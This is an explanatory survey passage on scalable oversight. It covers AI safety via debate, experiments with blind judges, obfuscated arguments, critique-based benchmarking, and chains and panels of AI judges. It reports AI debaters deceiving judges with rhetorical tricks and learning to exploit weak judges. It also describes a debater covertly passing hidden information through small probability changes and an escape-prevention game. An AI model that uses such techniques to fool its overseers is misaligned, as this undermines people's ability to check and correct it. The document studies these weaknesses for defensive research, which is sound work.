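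A debate can let a judge catch a false count without checking every number. Suppose Alice says that there are 169 primes up to 1,000, when there are really 168. The judge can test whether one number is prime but has no time to test a thousand. Alice must say how many primes lie in each half, for example 95 up to 500 and 74 above it. Her two counts have to add up to 169, so at least one is wrong, and Bob, who knows the true counts, picks the upper half. Alice splits that half, Bob picks again, and after ten halvings they reach a single number, say 871, which Alice has to claim is prime. The judge finds that 871 is 13 × 67, and Bob wins. If Alice had told the truth from the start, Bob would have had no wrong count to pick. The judge only has to add a few pairs of numbers and test one number for primality. For a million numbers, the debate would take twenty halvings.

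The judge may not need to know what the words mean. Suppose the debaters agree that a free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that there is only one forgetful functor, and that it has only one left adjoint. If Alice then denies that there is only one free functor, a judge who has never heard of functors can see that she is wrong. Irving and colleagues imagine settling a dispute over a proof several thousand pages long this way, and expect the idea to make readers uneasy. People may be bad at checking statements full of unfamiliar words, and a debater might slip in a flaw that the other misses.

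### What the comparison with complexity classes says

Irving and colleagues support the proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. They replace the judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The questions H can answer alone make up the class P. If an AI system can give H a piece of evidence, H can also settle the questions in NP, where every "yes" answer has evidence that is quick to check, such as a number's factors.

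Debate adds an opponent. If each side makes one statement, Alice can win when

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

where q is the question, x is Alice's statement, y is Bob's reply, and 1 is a verdict for Alice. Each further exchange adds another "there is" and another "for every". If the number of exchanges may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE. This class contains all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, including the counting of primes and perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

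The theorem assumes that both debaters argue perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge applies H without mistakes. Irving and colleagues do not expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE. But the result shows that limited computing power need not stop a judge from supervising far more powerful systems.

Debate can make up for a judge's limited perception only if it ends in something the judge can perceive. H works only from the question and the statements, so they must contain whatever decides the debate. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if the judge never sees the coin. The examiner with the red and green cards would have the same problem, unless the debate ended in something the examiner could perceive, such as the reading of a trusted colour meter.

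### A judge who sees four pixels

Irving and colleagues tested the idea on a judge that could not see the picture being debated. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset, and one named the right digit while the other named a wrong one. The debaters then took turns revealing single pixels of the digit to the judge, four in total in one version and six in another. They could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them. The judge, a neural network trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels, chose whichever of the two named digits fitted the revealed pixels better. The debaters were search programs that could try out thousands of continuations on the judge before each move.

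| What the judge had to go on | Right with 4 pixels | Right with 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels, no debate | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Debate in which the liar need not name a digit | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Debate in which the liar names one digit at the start | 85.2% | 88.9% |

Irving and colleagues compare the first row with the last, which exaggerates the benefit of debate because the judge chose among ten digits in the first row and only two in the last. Guessing between two digits would still have scored below 50 per cent, because the liar counted as the winner if any of the nine wrong digits would have worked. Comparing the first row with the middle one is fairer, since the judge in the middle row also chose among all ten digits and any wrong choice was a win for the liar. Debate still helped, by 11.5 points with four pixels and 15 with six. Making the liar name a digit helped much more,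 because a liar who has claimed an 8 cannot switch to a 3 when the pixels start to look like a 3.

In most of the lies that worked, the debater claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. For example, the judge readily mistook a 5 for an 8. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because debaters could reveal only pixels belonging to the digit. To refute an 8, the honest debater would have needed to show a blank spot where an 8 has ink.

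This judge was not shown the picture, but it had learned what digits look like from thousands of labelled examples. Someone who did not know what a tumour looks like would learn very little from four genuine pixels of a scan.

A judge can learn more from a little evidence when the debaters can also make claims in words. In an informal version with people, the picture shows a cat or a dog, and the two debaters, Alice and Bob, may each reveal only one pixel. If Alice says a spot is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal that pixel and win. If he doesn't, the judge has good reason to believe the spot is green without having seen it.

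### Judges who have not read the story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used human debaters and hid a text instead of a picture. The questions were about science-fiction stories of roughly 28,000 characters, which the debaters could read and the judge could not. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debating team. One argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, and each could quote up to 250 characters of the story per turn, with genuine quotations highlighted. In 91 per cent of debates, the judges began with almost no idea which answer was right, giving each a probability between 45 and 55 per cent.

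Michael and colleagues also ran consultancies to test whether having an opponent mattered. In a consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge asks questions. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after debates and 74 per cent after consultancies, although the debates were about a third shorter. After debates, 46 per cent of the errors arose because the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which should happen less often as debaters improve. After consultancies, 52 per cent of the errors were due to the consultant obscuring the evidence, which should happen more often as consultants improve.

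When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate did no better than consultancy. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a later experiment by Khan and colleagues in which stronger AI consultants, as expected, persuaded judges more often and so made them less accurate.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine sets of questions, with language models as judges. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on every type of task, but not always more accurate than when they answered alone.

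| Type of question | What the judge lacked | Effect of debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| About a text | The text | Better, except with the weakest judge |
| Science, mathematics, logic and general knowledge | Only the debaters' ability | Slightly better, no different or worse, depending on the judge |
| With pictures | Nothing | No clear difference |

On the first type, the judges did best when they could read the text themselves, so debate recovered only part of the missing information. The second type is closer to a task that no evaluator understands, because the debaters have no text to quote from. On these questions, debate helped GPT-3.5, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro and hurt the weakest judge, Gemma 7B. We can learn little about a judge that cannot see from the questions with pictures, because the judge saw the pictures and was the same model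 as the debaters.

Beating consultancy is not a demanding test. As Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) observe in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, hearing both sides will naturally work better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. They also argue that the judge's accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time, so a judge who always believed it would have been very accurate. They propose instead to measure how much better a system persuades the judge when it argues for the truth than when it argues for a falsehood, which gives a judge who believes everything a score of zero. In a small trial with 100 questions, debate did best on this measure, and consultancy did worse than a judge who heard no arguments.

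Kenton and colleagues found a similar weakness when they looked only at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. If that answer was wrong, weak judges usually accepted it. When an opponent argued against it, the judges noticed the error much more often, but they also rejected more right answers.

### Newer trials, with blind judges and with people

In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) used a text-only language model to judge debates about pictures it could not see. They put questions about the pictures to four small models that accept both images and text. Whenever two of them disagreed, each defended its own answer to the judge. The judge read the arguments and a description of the picture from each debater, but had no verified evidence, such as pixels or quotations, to check them against.

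On questions where two models disagreed, the models' own answers were right 30.7 to 55.0 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The judge was right 46.5 to 59.9 per cent of the time after consultancy and 58.6 to 60.5 per cent after debate. Most of the improvement for the weaker models came from hearing a better opponent. The fairest comparison is with the best model, Qwen2.5-VL, which scored 55.0 per cent alone and 60.5 per cent with debate. A judge who cannot see the task can therefore do slightly better than the best model it hears from, presumably by noticing when an argument contradicts itself or the debater's own description. The judge was still wrong about two times in five after debate, and debate could make the answers worse when one debater was much more accurate than the other.

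Results with human judges are also modest. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debates improved people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9 per cent, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3 per cent. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides on scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about. Their experiments involved 507 people. Judges picked the true statement from a pair 41.3 per cent of the time before reading a debate and 57.6 per cent of the time afterwards. Consultancy made no significant difference.

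The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the judges started below chance. Their accuracy would have risen to 50 per cent even if the debates had merely confused them into guessing. When Carro and colleagues asked a different question on the same subject after the debate, the gain was too small to distinguish from random variation. Groups of judges did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent under weighted voting.

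Debaters can also sway a judge with rhetorical tricks. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read a debate about a detective story they had not seen. One language model accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a trick such as needless jargon, a logical fallacy or extra length. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. Only 30 per cent of the participants correctly identified the side using a trick.

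In the same experiment, judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. The difference may come from the stories rather than the order, because the honest side always spoke first in two of the four stories and always second in the other two. Overall, the judges were right only about half the time, no better than guessing. The stories were hard, since the innocent suspect was the one readers of the original story had been most inclined to blame.

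In these trials, models followed instructions to argue a side. Training models to win debates could make them better at finding errors or at fooling the judge. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment in which training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In the debate about primes, Bob always knew which half contained the error, but a real debater may know only that there is an error somewhere. Suppose Alice claims that a certain 400-digit number has no factor between 2 and its square root. Bob knows from a quick test that the number is not prime, so it must have such a factor, but he cannot find it. Alice splits the range in two and claims that neither half contains a factor. Bob can only guess which half to challenge. If there is just one such factor, the chance that he guesses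 correctly through ten splits is about one in a thousand, and reaching a single number would take more than 600. The judge will almost certainly end up checking a number that, as Alice said, is not a factor, and she will win.

Here the judge could settle the dispute by running Bob's quick test. Often no such test exists, and Bob can only insist that there must be a mistake somewhere. The judge cannot treat that as a refutation, because a liar could say the same about any long, correct argument. Researchers call flawed arguments whose mistake the opponent can't locate obfuscated arguments, after a December 2020 post that *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) cites. Alice may not know where the flaw is either, so comparing the debaters' knowledge would not expose it.

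One reply is to restrict debate to tasks on which an honest debater can always keep up with a dishonest one. In the original theory, the honest side might need exponentially many steps of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side needs only polynomially many steps, even if the liar uses exponentially many.

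*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes one of these protocols in detail. The task must be written as a computation made of small steps, some of which require a human judgement. Each step comes out as 0 or 1, and one debater, Alice, states the probability of a 1. To prevent either debater from rigging the result, Alice and her opponent, Bob, each supply a random number between 0 and 1. The two numbers are added, and only the part after the decimal point is kept. The step comes out as 1 if that part is below Alice's probability, and as 0 otherwise. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 add up to 1.3, which leaves 0.3, so the step comes out as 1 if Alice stated a probability of 0.4. Bob may stop the debate at any step where he thinks Alice's probability is wrong, and the judge then examines only that step. Because Bob can check every step, Alice cannot hide a flaw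 in any of them.

The protocol doesn't help with the 400-digit number, because nobody knows a short computation that would find the factor. It can also involve a lot of work for the judge, who must take 192d² log 100 samples to estimate a disputed probability accurately enough for the proof. Here d is at least 150K, and K measures how strongly errors in individual judgements can affect the final result. Even with K = 1, a dispute over a human judgement would take about 20 million samples or more. Nobody could run this version with people, although the constants in such proofs are often far larger than needed in practice.

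*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses arguments with hidden flaws. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into parts. The other, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being right, so it doesn't have to find the faulty one. If an argument has 100 independent steps and the estimator gives each a 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is only about 37 per cent, so the argument no longer establishes its conclusion. To win, the prover has to show that one of the probabilities is wrong, which is difficult if it doesn't know where the flaw is. The paper's guarantee holds only for arguments whose conclusions survive small changes in these probabilities. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), another theoretical paper, studies how little of a debate the judge needs to inspect.

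These results assume that the judge carries out the final check reliably. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out what happens when a person sometimes gets it wrong. They build on interactive proofs, procedures in which a weak verifier tests a powerful prover's claim by asking questions. For example, a verifier can check the product of two large tables of numbers by multiplying both sides by a random column of zeros and ones. This takes much less work than repeating the whole multiplication and exposes a wrong product at least half the time. Five such checks let a wrong product through at most one time in 32. But if a person carries out each check correctly 95 per cent of the time, they get all five right only 77 per cent of the time, and one slip can be enough to reject a true product. Extra checks therefore catch more false claims but also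 reject more true ones.

Random checks work well here because an error in the product is likely to show up in each of them. But if a conference timetable has to meet 1,000 requirements and breaks one, checking one requirement at random finds the problem only once in a thousand times. A random check is similarly unlikely to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. Zhang and colleagues also recall an experiment from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied so much that the combined verdict was unreliable. This is discouraging for debates meant to end in a single step.

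Even a debate that reaches the right verdict may mislead the judge about something else. Holland and colleagues prove that Alice can change her probabilities by amounts too small to lose the debate, and so pass on information about an unrelated question. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose an extra check for persistent deviations, which limits this strategy but requires more work from the judge.

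### Letting an answer stand until somebody refutes it

The judge of a debate has to decide which side is right, but in critique-resilient benchmarking, the method of Marro and colleagues, the judge only has to decide whether one alleged mistake is real. An answer counts as correct until a critic produces a witness of error. This is a short piece of evidence, such as a counterexample, that proves the answer wrong and that the judge can check by itself. Each contest involves two models, an author and an answerer.

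1. The author writes a question and its own answer. The answerer may attack either, and if the attack succeeds, the question drops out.
2. The answerer gives its own answer, or admits failure and loses.
3. The author either accepts the answer, in which case the answerer wins, or names a mistake in it.
4. The two models argue about the alleged mistake for up to five turns each, and either may concede.
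5. All the other models vote on it. If they are not unanimous, a person decides, and if the person cannot, the contest does not count.

Authors must answer their own questions, so they cannot win by asking something impossible. They can also complain that an examinee's answer leaves out steps needed to verify it. If the judges agree, the examinee loses, even if the answer is right. The judges' inability to follow an answer then counts as the examinee's failure.

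Marro and colleagues ran the method with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model had up to five attempts to write a valid question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, and each question went to the seven other models. That allowed for up to 352 questions and 2,464 pairings of a question with an answering model, but only 1,897 pairings had a valid question. The four strongest models wrote valid questions in every area, while GPT-3.5 did so in only eight. The answering model won 1,226 of the contests, and the model that wrote the question won 671.

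They used the logistic formula to turn these results into ratings, treating each question's difficulty as a typical level for its author plus an adjustment for that question. Ratings fitted to part of the data predicted 92 per cent of the remaining results, while always predicting the more common result would have been right for 65 per cent. The ratings for answering also had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with scores in three mathematics competitions. As with Han and colleagues' contest, such figures are easier to reach when the models differ greatly in ability, and here four models were far ahead of the other four.

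### Could people judge stronger systems this way?

The people who settled disputed claims had at least a master's degree in mathematics or computer science, and the work took about 90 hours. Marro and colleagues wanted to know whether such judges could cope with systems much more capable than themselves. As a proxy, they had each of the eight models judge the claims in place of the people. GPT-3.5, the weakest, agreed with the human verdict on 93 per cent of the claims, slightly more often than GPT-5.2. The rankings were nearly the same whichever model judged, with rank correlations of at least 0.97.

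People judged only 61 claims in the main experiment, while the ratings are based on 1,897 contests, so replacing the people with GPT-3.5 could not have changed the rankings much, however badly it judged. Stable rankings would therefore be weak evidence that GPT-3.5 can judge disputes between much more capable models, or that people might be able to do the same for systems much more capable than they are.

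The claims may also have been easy. When the panels of models were unanimous, they upheld 566 criticisms and rejected 10, so a judge who upheld everything would have matched 98 per cent of these verdicts. Only the disputed claims went to people, and these may have been more evenly balanced. Yet GPT-3.5 agreed with Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models, on every one of them. GPT-3.5 is unlikely to have followed advanced mathematics that well. More probably, most of the verdicts went the same way or depended on something simpler.

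A judge who doesn't understand the mathematics can still recognize an admission of error. The answerer could admit a mistake during the argument, and the instructions told judges to treat this as confirmation. But a system determined to win would not admit one. The human verdicts are also not an independent standard, because the people who gave them could use any tools, including language models, and could skip questions outside their competence.

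The experiment shows that a weak judge can apply the procedure when the models cooperate. A stricter test would mix false accusations with true ones and have a capable model defend both without conceding. Existing results give some reason to expect difficulty. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of several forms of oversight, including debate, in which every form succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

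### Reading a ceiling from debates

A debate settles one answer, and the trials above mostly report averages over a set of questions. To look for a ceiling, an evaluator would have to hold debates on tasks of increasing difficulty and plot how often the judge approves the system's answers. The judge's errors would then affect the curve. If the system is right with probability s, and the judge recognises right and wrong answers with the same probability j, then

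share approved = s × j + (1 − s) × (1 − j)

Suppose a system is right 95 per cent of the time at every difficulty tested, but the judge's reliability falls from 95 to 70 and then 50 per cent as the arguments become harder to follow. The share of the system's answers that the judge approves then falls from 90.5 to 68 and then 50 per cent. An evaluator who places the system's limit at the difficulty where approval reaches 50 per cent would mistake the judge's limit for the system's.

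An evaluator who knows j can correct for it:

s = (share approved + j − 1) / (2j − 1)

If the judge approves 68 per cent of answers and j is 70 per cent, s is 0.38/0.40, or 95 per cent. The evaluator could measure j by including questions with known answers, provided they are as hard to judge as the others. The correction becomes less reliable as the judge's accuracy approaches chance. When j is 55 per cent, an error of one point in the share approved becomes an error of ten points in s. At 50 per cent, the formula divides by zero and the verdicts contain no information about the system.

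Critique-resilient benchmarking tends to err in the other direction. It counts an answer as right if nobody can refute it, so the curve can stay high after the system has started to fail if the tasks become too hard for the critics. In the experiment, the four strongest models won between 84 and 100 per cent of the contests on one another's questions. Those scores might reflect right answers or mistakes that the models that wrote the questions missed, and they include only questions that those models could apparently answer themselves.

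A system can also lose a debate because it argues badly for a right answer, as some of the human debaters did, or because the debate is too short. Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it. For instance, if the question is who wins a game and the debate allows 100 moves, a debater could claim that the game will last longer. It could prove this by surviving 100 moves against an opponent trying to win quickly. The judge then learns that the question can't be settled in a debate of this length, and the evaluator can leave it out instead of counting it as a failure.

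## What is gained and lost when other AI systems do the judging?

In a debate, the weaker party gives the verdict. An evaluator who does not trust that verdict can have another AI system judge instead. This practice, called delegated evaluation, is already routine. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes developers using AI verdicts to compare models, filter training data and reward models during training.

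### Judges, panels, helpers and chains

The simplest arrangement is a single judge, a language model that reads a question and one or more answers and returns a verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study, proposed having the judge either choose the better of two answers or give one answer a score. It warned that replacing the judge would probably shift scores more than choices. A panel combines votes from several judges, or several votes from the same judge.

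Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification, a way to split up questions that are too large for any available judge. An expert breaks the question into smaller ones, copies of an AI system answer those, and the expert combines the answers. The system then learns to give the combined answer directly, which makes it a better helper in the next round. The expert never has to take in everything at once. For example, to find the largest risks in a hundred-page design document, they could read a few passages and leave the rest to the copies.

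One test task gives a rule for shuffling 64 items and asks where an item ends up after as many as 64 shuffles. For 64 shuffles, anyone can split the question by asking where the item is after 32, and then where an item starting there would be after 32 more. On five artificial tasks of this kind, the system learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a fixed program did the splitting, so the experiments do not show whether people can split real questions this way.

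*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) introduced recursive reward modelling, in which AI helpers assist a person in judging another AI system's work. To judge a novel written by an AI system, a person might have one helper summarise the plot, another check the grammar and another follow how the characters develop. The person first trains the helpers on these simpler tasks, then uses them to train the system that writes the novel. The method assumes that judging is easier than doing, and that each helper's task is simpler than the one it helps to judge. The list of things to check must also be complete, because the system may do anything in a respect that nobody checks. The paper leaves open whether the helpers' mistakes grow or shrink from one round to the next.

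Splitting a task into parts helps a judge who can't take in the whole task at once, but not one who can't perceive the difference that matters. For example, an examiner who can't tell red cards from green ones still can't tell them apart after cutting them into pieces.

A person can vouch for an AI system slightly more capable than they are, that system can vouch for a slightly stronger one, and so on up to the system being tested. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls this chain nested scalable oversight.

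### The case for small steps

People delegate judging to AI systems partly to save time, but the main reason here is that a stronger judge may notice what people cannot, such as a flaw in a fifty-page proof. Supporters of chains of AI judges also hope that a judge can supervise a slightly stronger system much more reliably than a far stronger one.

Engels and colleagues calculate how likely such a chain of oversight is to work. They model each link as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to fool it. They use the Elo formula from chess to calculate the overseer's chance of winning each game, then multiply these chances to get the chance that the whole chain works.

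Suppose overseeing is easier than fooling, so an overseer beats an equally capable opponent 91 per cent of the time, an advantage of 400 points. Suppose also that both skills rise by one point with each point of general ability, and that the examinee is 800 points above the first overseer.

| Links in the chain | Gap at each link | Chance that each link holds | Chance that the chain holds |
|---|---|---|---|
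| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

Four links are almost four times as likely to succeed as one. With eight, the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps. The whole benefit depends on the overseer's initial advantage. Without it, equally capable opponents would be evenly matched, and one gap of 800 points would give a 1 per cent chance of success, while two gaps of 400 points would give only 0.8 per cent. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best in that case.

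They then tested real models in four games and measured general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. In debate, the judge is the overseer and the debaters try to persuade it. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but not better at winning as debaters, which is encouraging for someone choosing a judge. Two other sets of questions showed a similar pattern, while on a fourth neither judging nor debating skill changed much with general ability.

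When the debaters are rated 400 points above the judge, the fitted ratings predict success 51.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a judge who tosses a coin. The estimates for the other games, with the best number of links, were 13.5 per cent for finding a hidden traitor among the players, 10.0 per cent for spotting a flaw planted in a program, and 9.4 per cent for preventing an AI system from escaping in a role-played scenario. Guessing almost never wins those games, so their figures are not directly comparable with the one for debate.

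Engels and colleagues tested only single links and calculated the results for chains. They also told the models to deceive, and a system trained to deceive might be better at it. The effect of a gap in ability also depends on the task. In the programming game, stronger models more often planted a flaw that worked, but their working flaws were no harder to spot.

### Who vouches for the judge?

Mahran describes a regress for the differences an evaluator can notice, and it applies equally to knowledge and skill. An evaluator who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones also cannot tell a good judge of those answers from a bad one, and a more capable judge would need checking too.

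A judge seems to need the ability it is judging, at least when it has no other information to rely on. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), judges answered each question themselves before marking the answer they were given. Their marking depended mainly on whether they knew the right answer. A judge that was confident in a wrong answer used it as the standard and marked right answers wrong.

The regress already appears in practice. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tests judges of code quality on 54 examples. Human experts scored 15 of them, and a model adjusted to agree with those experts labelled the other 39. On those 39, a judge's measured accuracy is its agreement with another model, a weakness the paper acknowledges.

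If each AI judge needs another judge to check it, the regress stops only when something other than a judge determines the correct answer, such as a planted solution, a machine check or a later event. A chain of judges can start from tasks with such answers, but beyond those tasks its reliability depends on how the judges' errors combine.

### How errors build up

Suppose each link in a chain is right 95 per cent of the time, regardless of the earlier links. Every link must be right, because a wrongly approved judge may approve anything. The probability that all the links are right is 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent, for a chain of five. It falls to 60 per cent for ten links and below 50 per cent for fourteen.

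For a chain of ten to be right 95 per cent of the time, each link would have to be right 99.5 per cent of the time. Showing that a single link is this reliable, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, would take about 600 tasks with known answers and no mistakes.

Errors may not be independent, however. Some flaws may escape nearly every judge, while others are easy to see. A right verdict is then a sign that the case is easy, so the next judge is more likely to be right as well. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, describe panels with a formula of this kind, the beta-binomial. For judges that are right 95 per cent of the time on average, the chance of another right verdict after i right ones is

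(0.95s + i) / (s + i), where s = 1/ρ − 1

Here ρ is the correlation between the judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always fail together. With a ρ of 0.7, the first judge has a 95 per cent chance of being right. When the earlier judges are right, the chance rises to 98.5 per cent for the second judge and 99.1 per cent for the third. Multiplying these chances gives the figures for a chain, and the same formula gives the chance that most members of a panel are right.

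| Arrangement | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.7 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of 5, every link right | 77% | 92% | 95% |
| Chain of 10, every link right | 60% | 90% | 95% |
| Chain of 20, every link right | 36% | 89% | 95% |
| Panel of 3, majority right | 99.3% | 95.2% | 95% |

When errors are correlated, a panel is nearly useless, while a chain is more reliable but its failures are harder to notice. A failed ten-link chain contains 1.2 wrong links on average if the errors are independent, and about five if the correlation is 0.7. With independent errors, a second opinion from another link would probably reveal the mistake, but at a correlation of 0.7 the other link may well have made it too.

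Real panels of AI judges resemble the table's column with correlated errors. Yang and colleagues measured correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 between repeated votes by MiniMax models, and at least 0.94 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. On LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 pairs of answers chosen to mislead judges, the smallest Qwen3 model chose the better answer 46.3 per cent of the time with one vote, 47.5 per cent with three and 48.2 per cent with five. Errors were still not independent when the panel mixed judges from different companies.

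### Mistakes that judge and examinee share

An AI judge is likely to approve a mistake it would have made itself. Suppose the system being tested answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge accepts those answers plus 30 wrong ones that the judge would also have given. The system appears to be right 80 per cent of the time at a difficulty where it has already reached the limit of its competence.

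Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied whether judges favour models that resemble them. Simple agreement is a poor measure of resemblance because two accurate models agree most of the time anyway. If each is right on 90 per cent of questions and their errors are unrelated, both are right on 81 per cent and both wrong on 1 per cent, so they match on 82 per cent by chance. An older measure, error consistency, corrects for this:

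k = (observed match − match expected by chance) / (1 − match expected by chance)

If the two models match on 91 per cent of questions, k is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refine this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probabilities the models assign to each option.

Goel and colleagues gave 39 models 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, once with a list of options and once without. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure how accurate each model was and how closely its mistakes resembled those of nine judges. The judges then marked the answers given without options as right or wrong, without an answer key. Every judge tended to give better marks to models whose mistakes were more like its own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this is expected, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After they controlled for accuracy,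 the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65.

One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, but only 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's. When the models were given answer options to choose from, Qwen2.5-7B had been right 41 per cent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51 per cent. The judge therefore ranked the two models in the wrong order and probably overrated both.

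The problem may grow as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this, and the cause is unclear. If the trend continues, evaluators will have the least varied judges for the systems whose mistakes are hardest for people to find.

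### Scores that move when the judge changes

Two accurate judges should give the same answer the same mark. Audits from 2026, which gave the same answers to different judges, show how far current judges are from doing this.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judges in about 541,000 judgements. They measured agreement with the reference labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the 350 items of JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. A judge's success on one benchmark poorly predicted its success on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench, which records which answers experts preferred, but twentieth on JudgeBench.

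Many judges were also less consistent on the harder questions. When the two answers swapped places, the median judge changed 9 per cent of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 17 per cent on JudgeBench, although two of the strongest judges became more consistent. Repeating a test does not expose this fault. Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts each time, but it strongly favoured the answer in one position and had one of the lowest kappas on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, which might have judged better with it on.

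Newer or larger judges are not always better. In the audit by Yang and colleagues, the largest Qwen3 judge (32 billion parameters) was right on 68 per cent of the LLMBar pairs, and the smallest (1.7 billion) on 46 per cent. On PandaLM, another set of comparisons, the largest scored 77 per cent and the smallest 78 per cent. Successive MiniMax releases did not reliably improve on any of the four datasets.

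An update can make a judge's scores useless for a particular task. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three judges score the same research proposals. The new version of Mistral-Small gave 93 per cent of proposals the same score, and 59 per cent of the proposals in the top 30 per cent changed. Its comments were still specific to each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones. It could therefore still read the proposals properly, but its scores no longer separated them well. The problem was limited to this task, since the new version could still tell good from bad when reviewing code.

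Replacing an AI judge can change the verdicts, but so can rerunning the same one. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) cites an experiment in which reruns changed between 0.13 and 9.7 per cent of the judges' verdicts, mostly on close calls.

Changing the judge often affects scores more than rankings. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026) reports that capable judges agree on which systems are strong and which are weak, but use different scales and disagree about the systems in the middle. This much agreement may be enough for choosing a product, but it is not enough for finding a system's ceiling, because a stricter judge lowers the whole response curve and so moves the point where it crosses one half.

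### Testing a judge on known answers

The most direct reason to trust a judge is that it has marked similar tasks correctly. The correction for a debate judge's errors used a single rate, but a judge may be better at recognising right answers than wrong ones. An evaluator can therefore measure two rates on known answers: the share t of right answers that the judge approves and the share f of wrong answers that it approves. If it later approves a share a of a system's answers, the system's real success rate is

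s = (a − f) / (t − f)

The answers used to check an AI judge, whose correctness is already known, must include many wrong ones, or a judge that accepts every answer will look accurate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) accounts for how often the judge accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones, and lets both rates differ between parts of a test. It reports that most evaluators either treat AI verdicts as the truth or make rough corrections.

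Some of an AI judge's errors, such as excess strictness, are easy to correct once someone has measured them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a legal expert and two students rescored 323 of an AI judge's decisions without seeing its marks. The judge marked about half a point lower than they did, out of five, but the models ranked in the same order.

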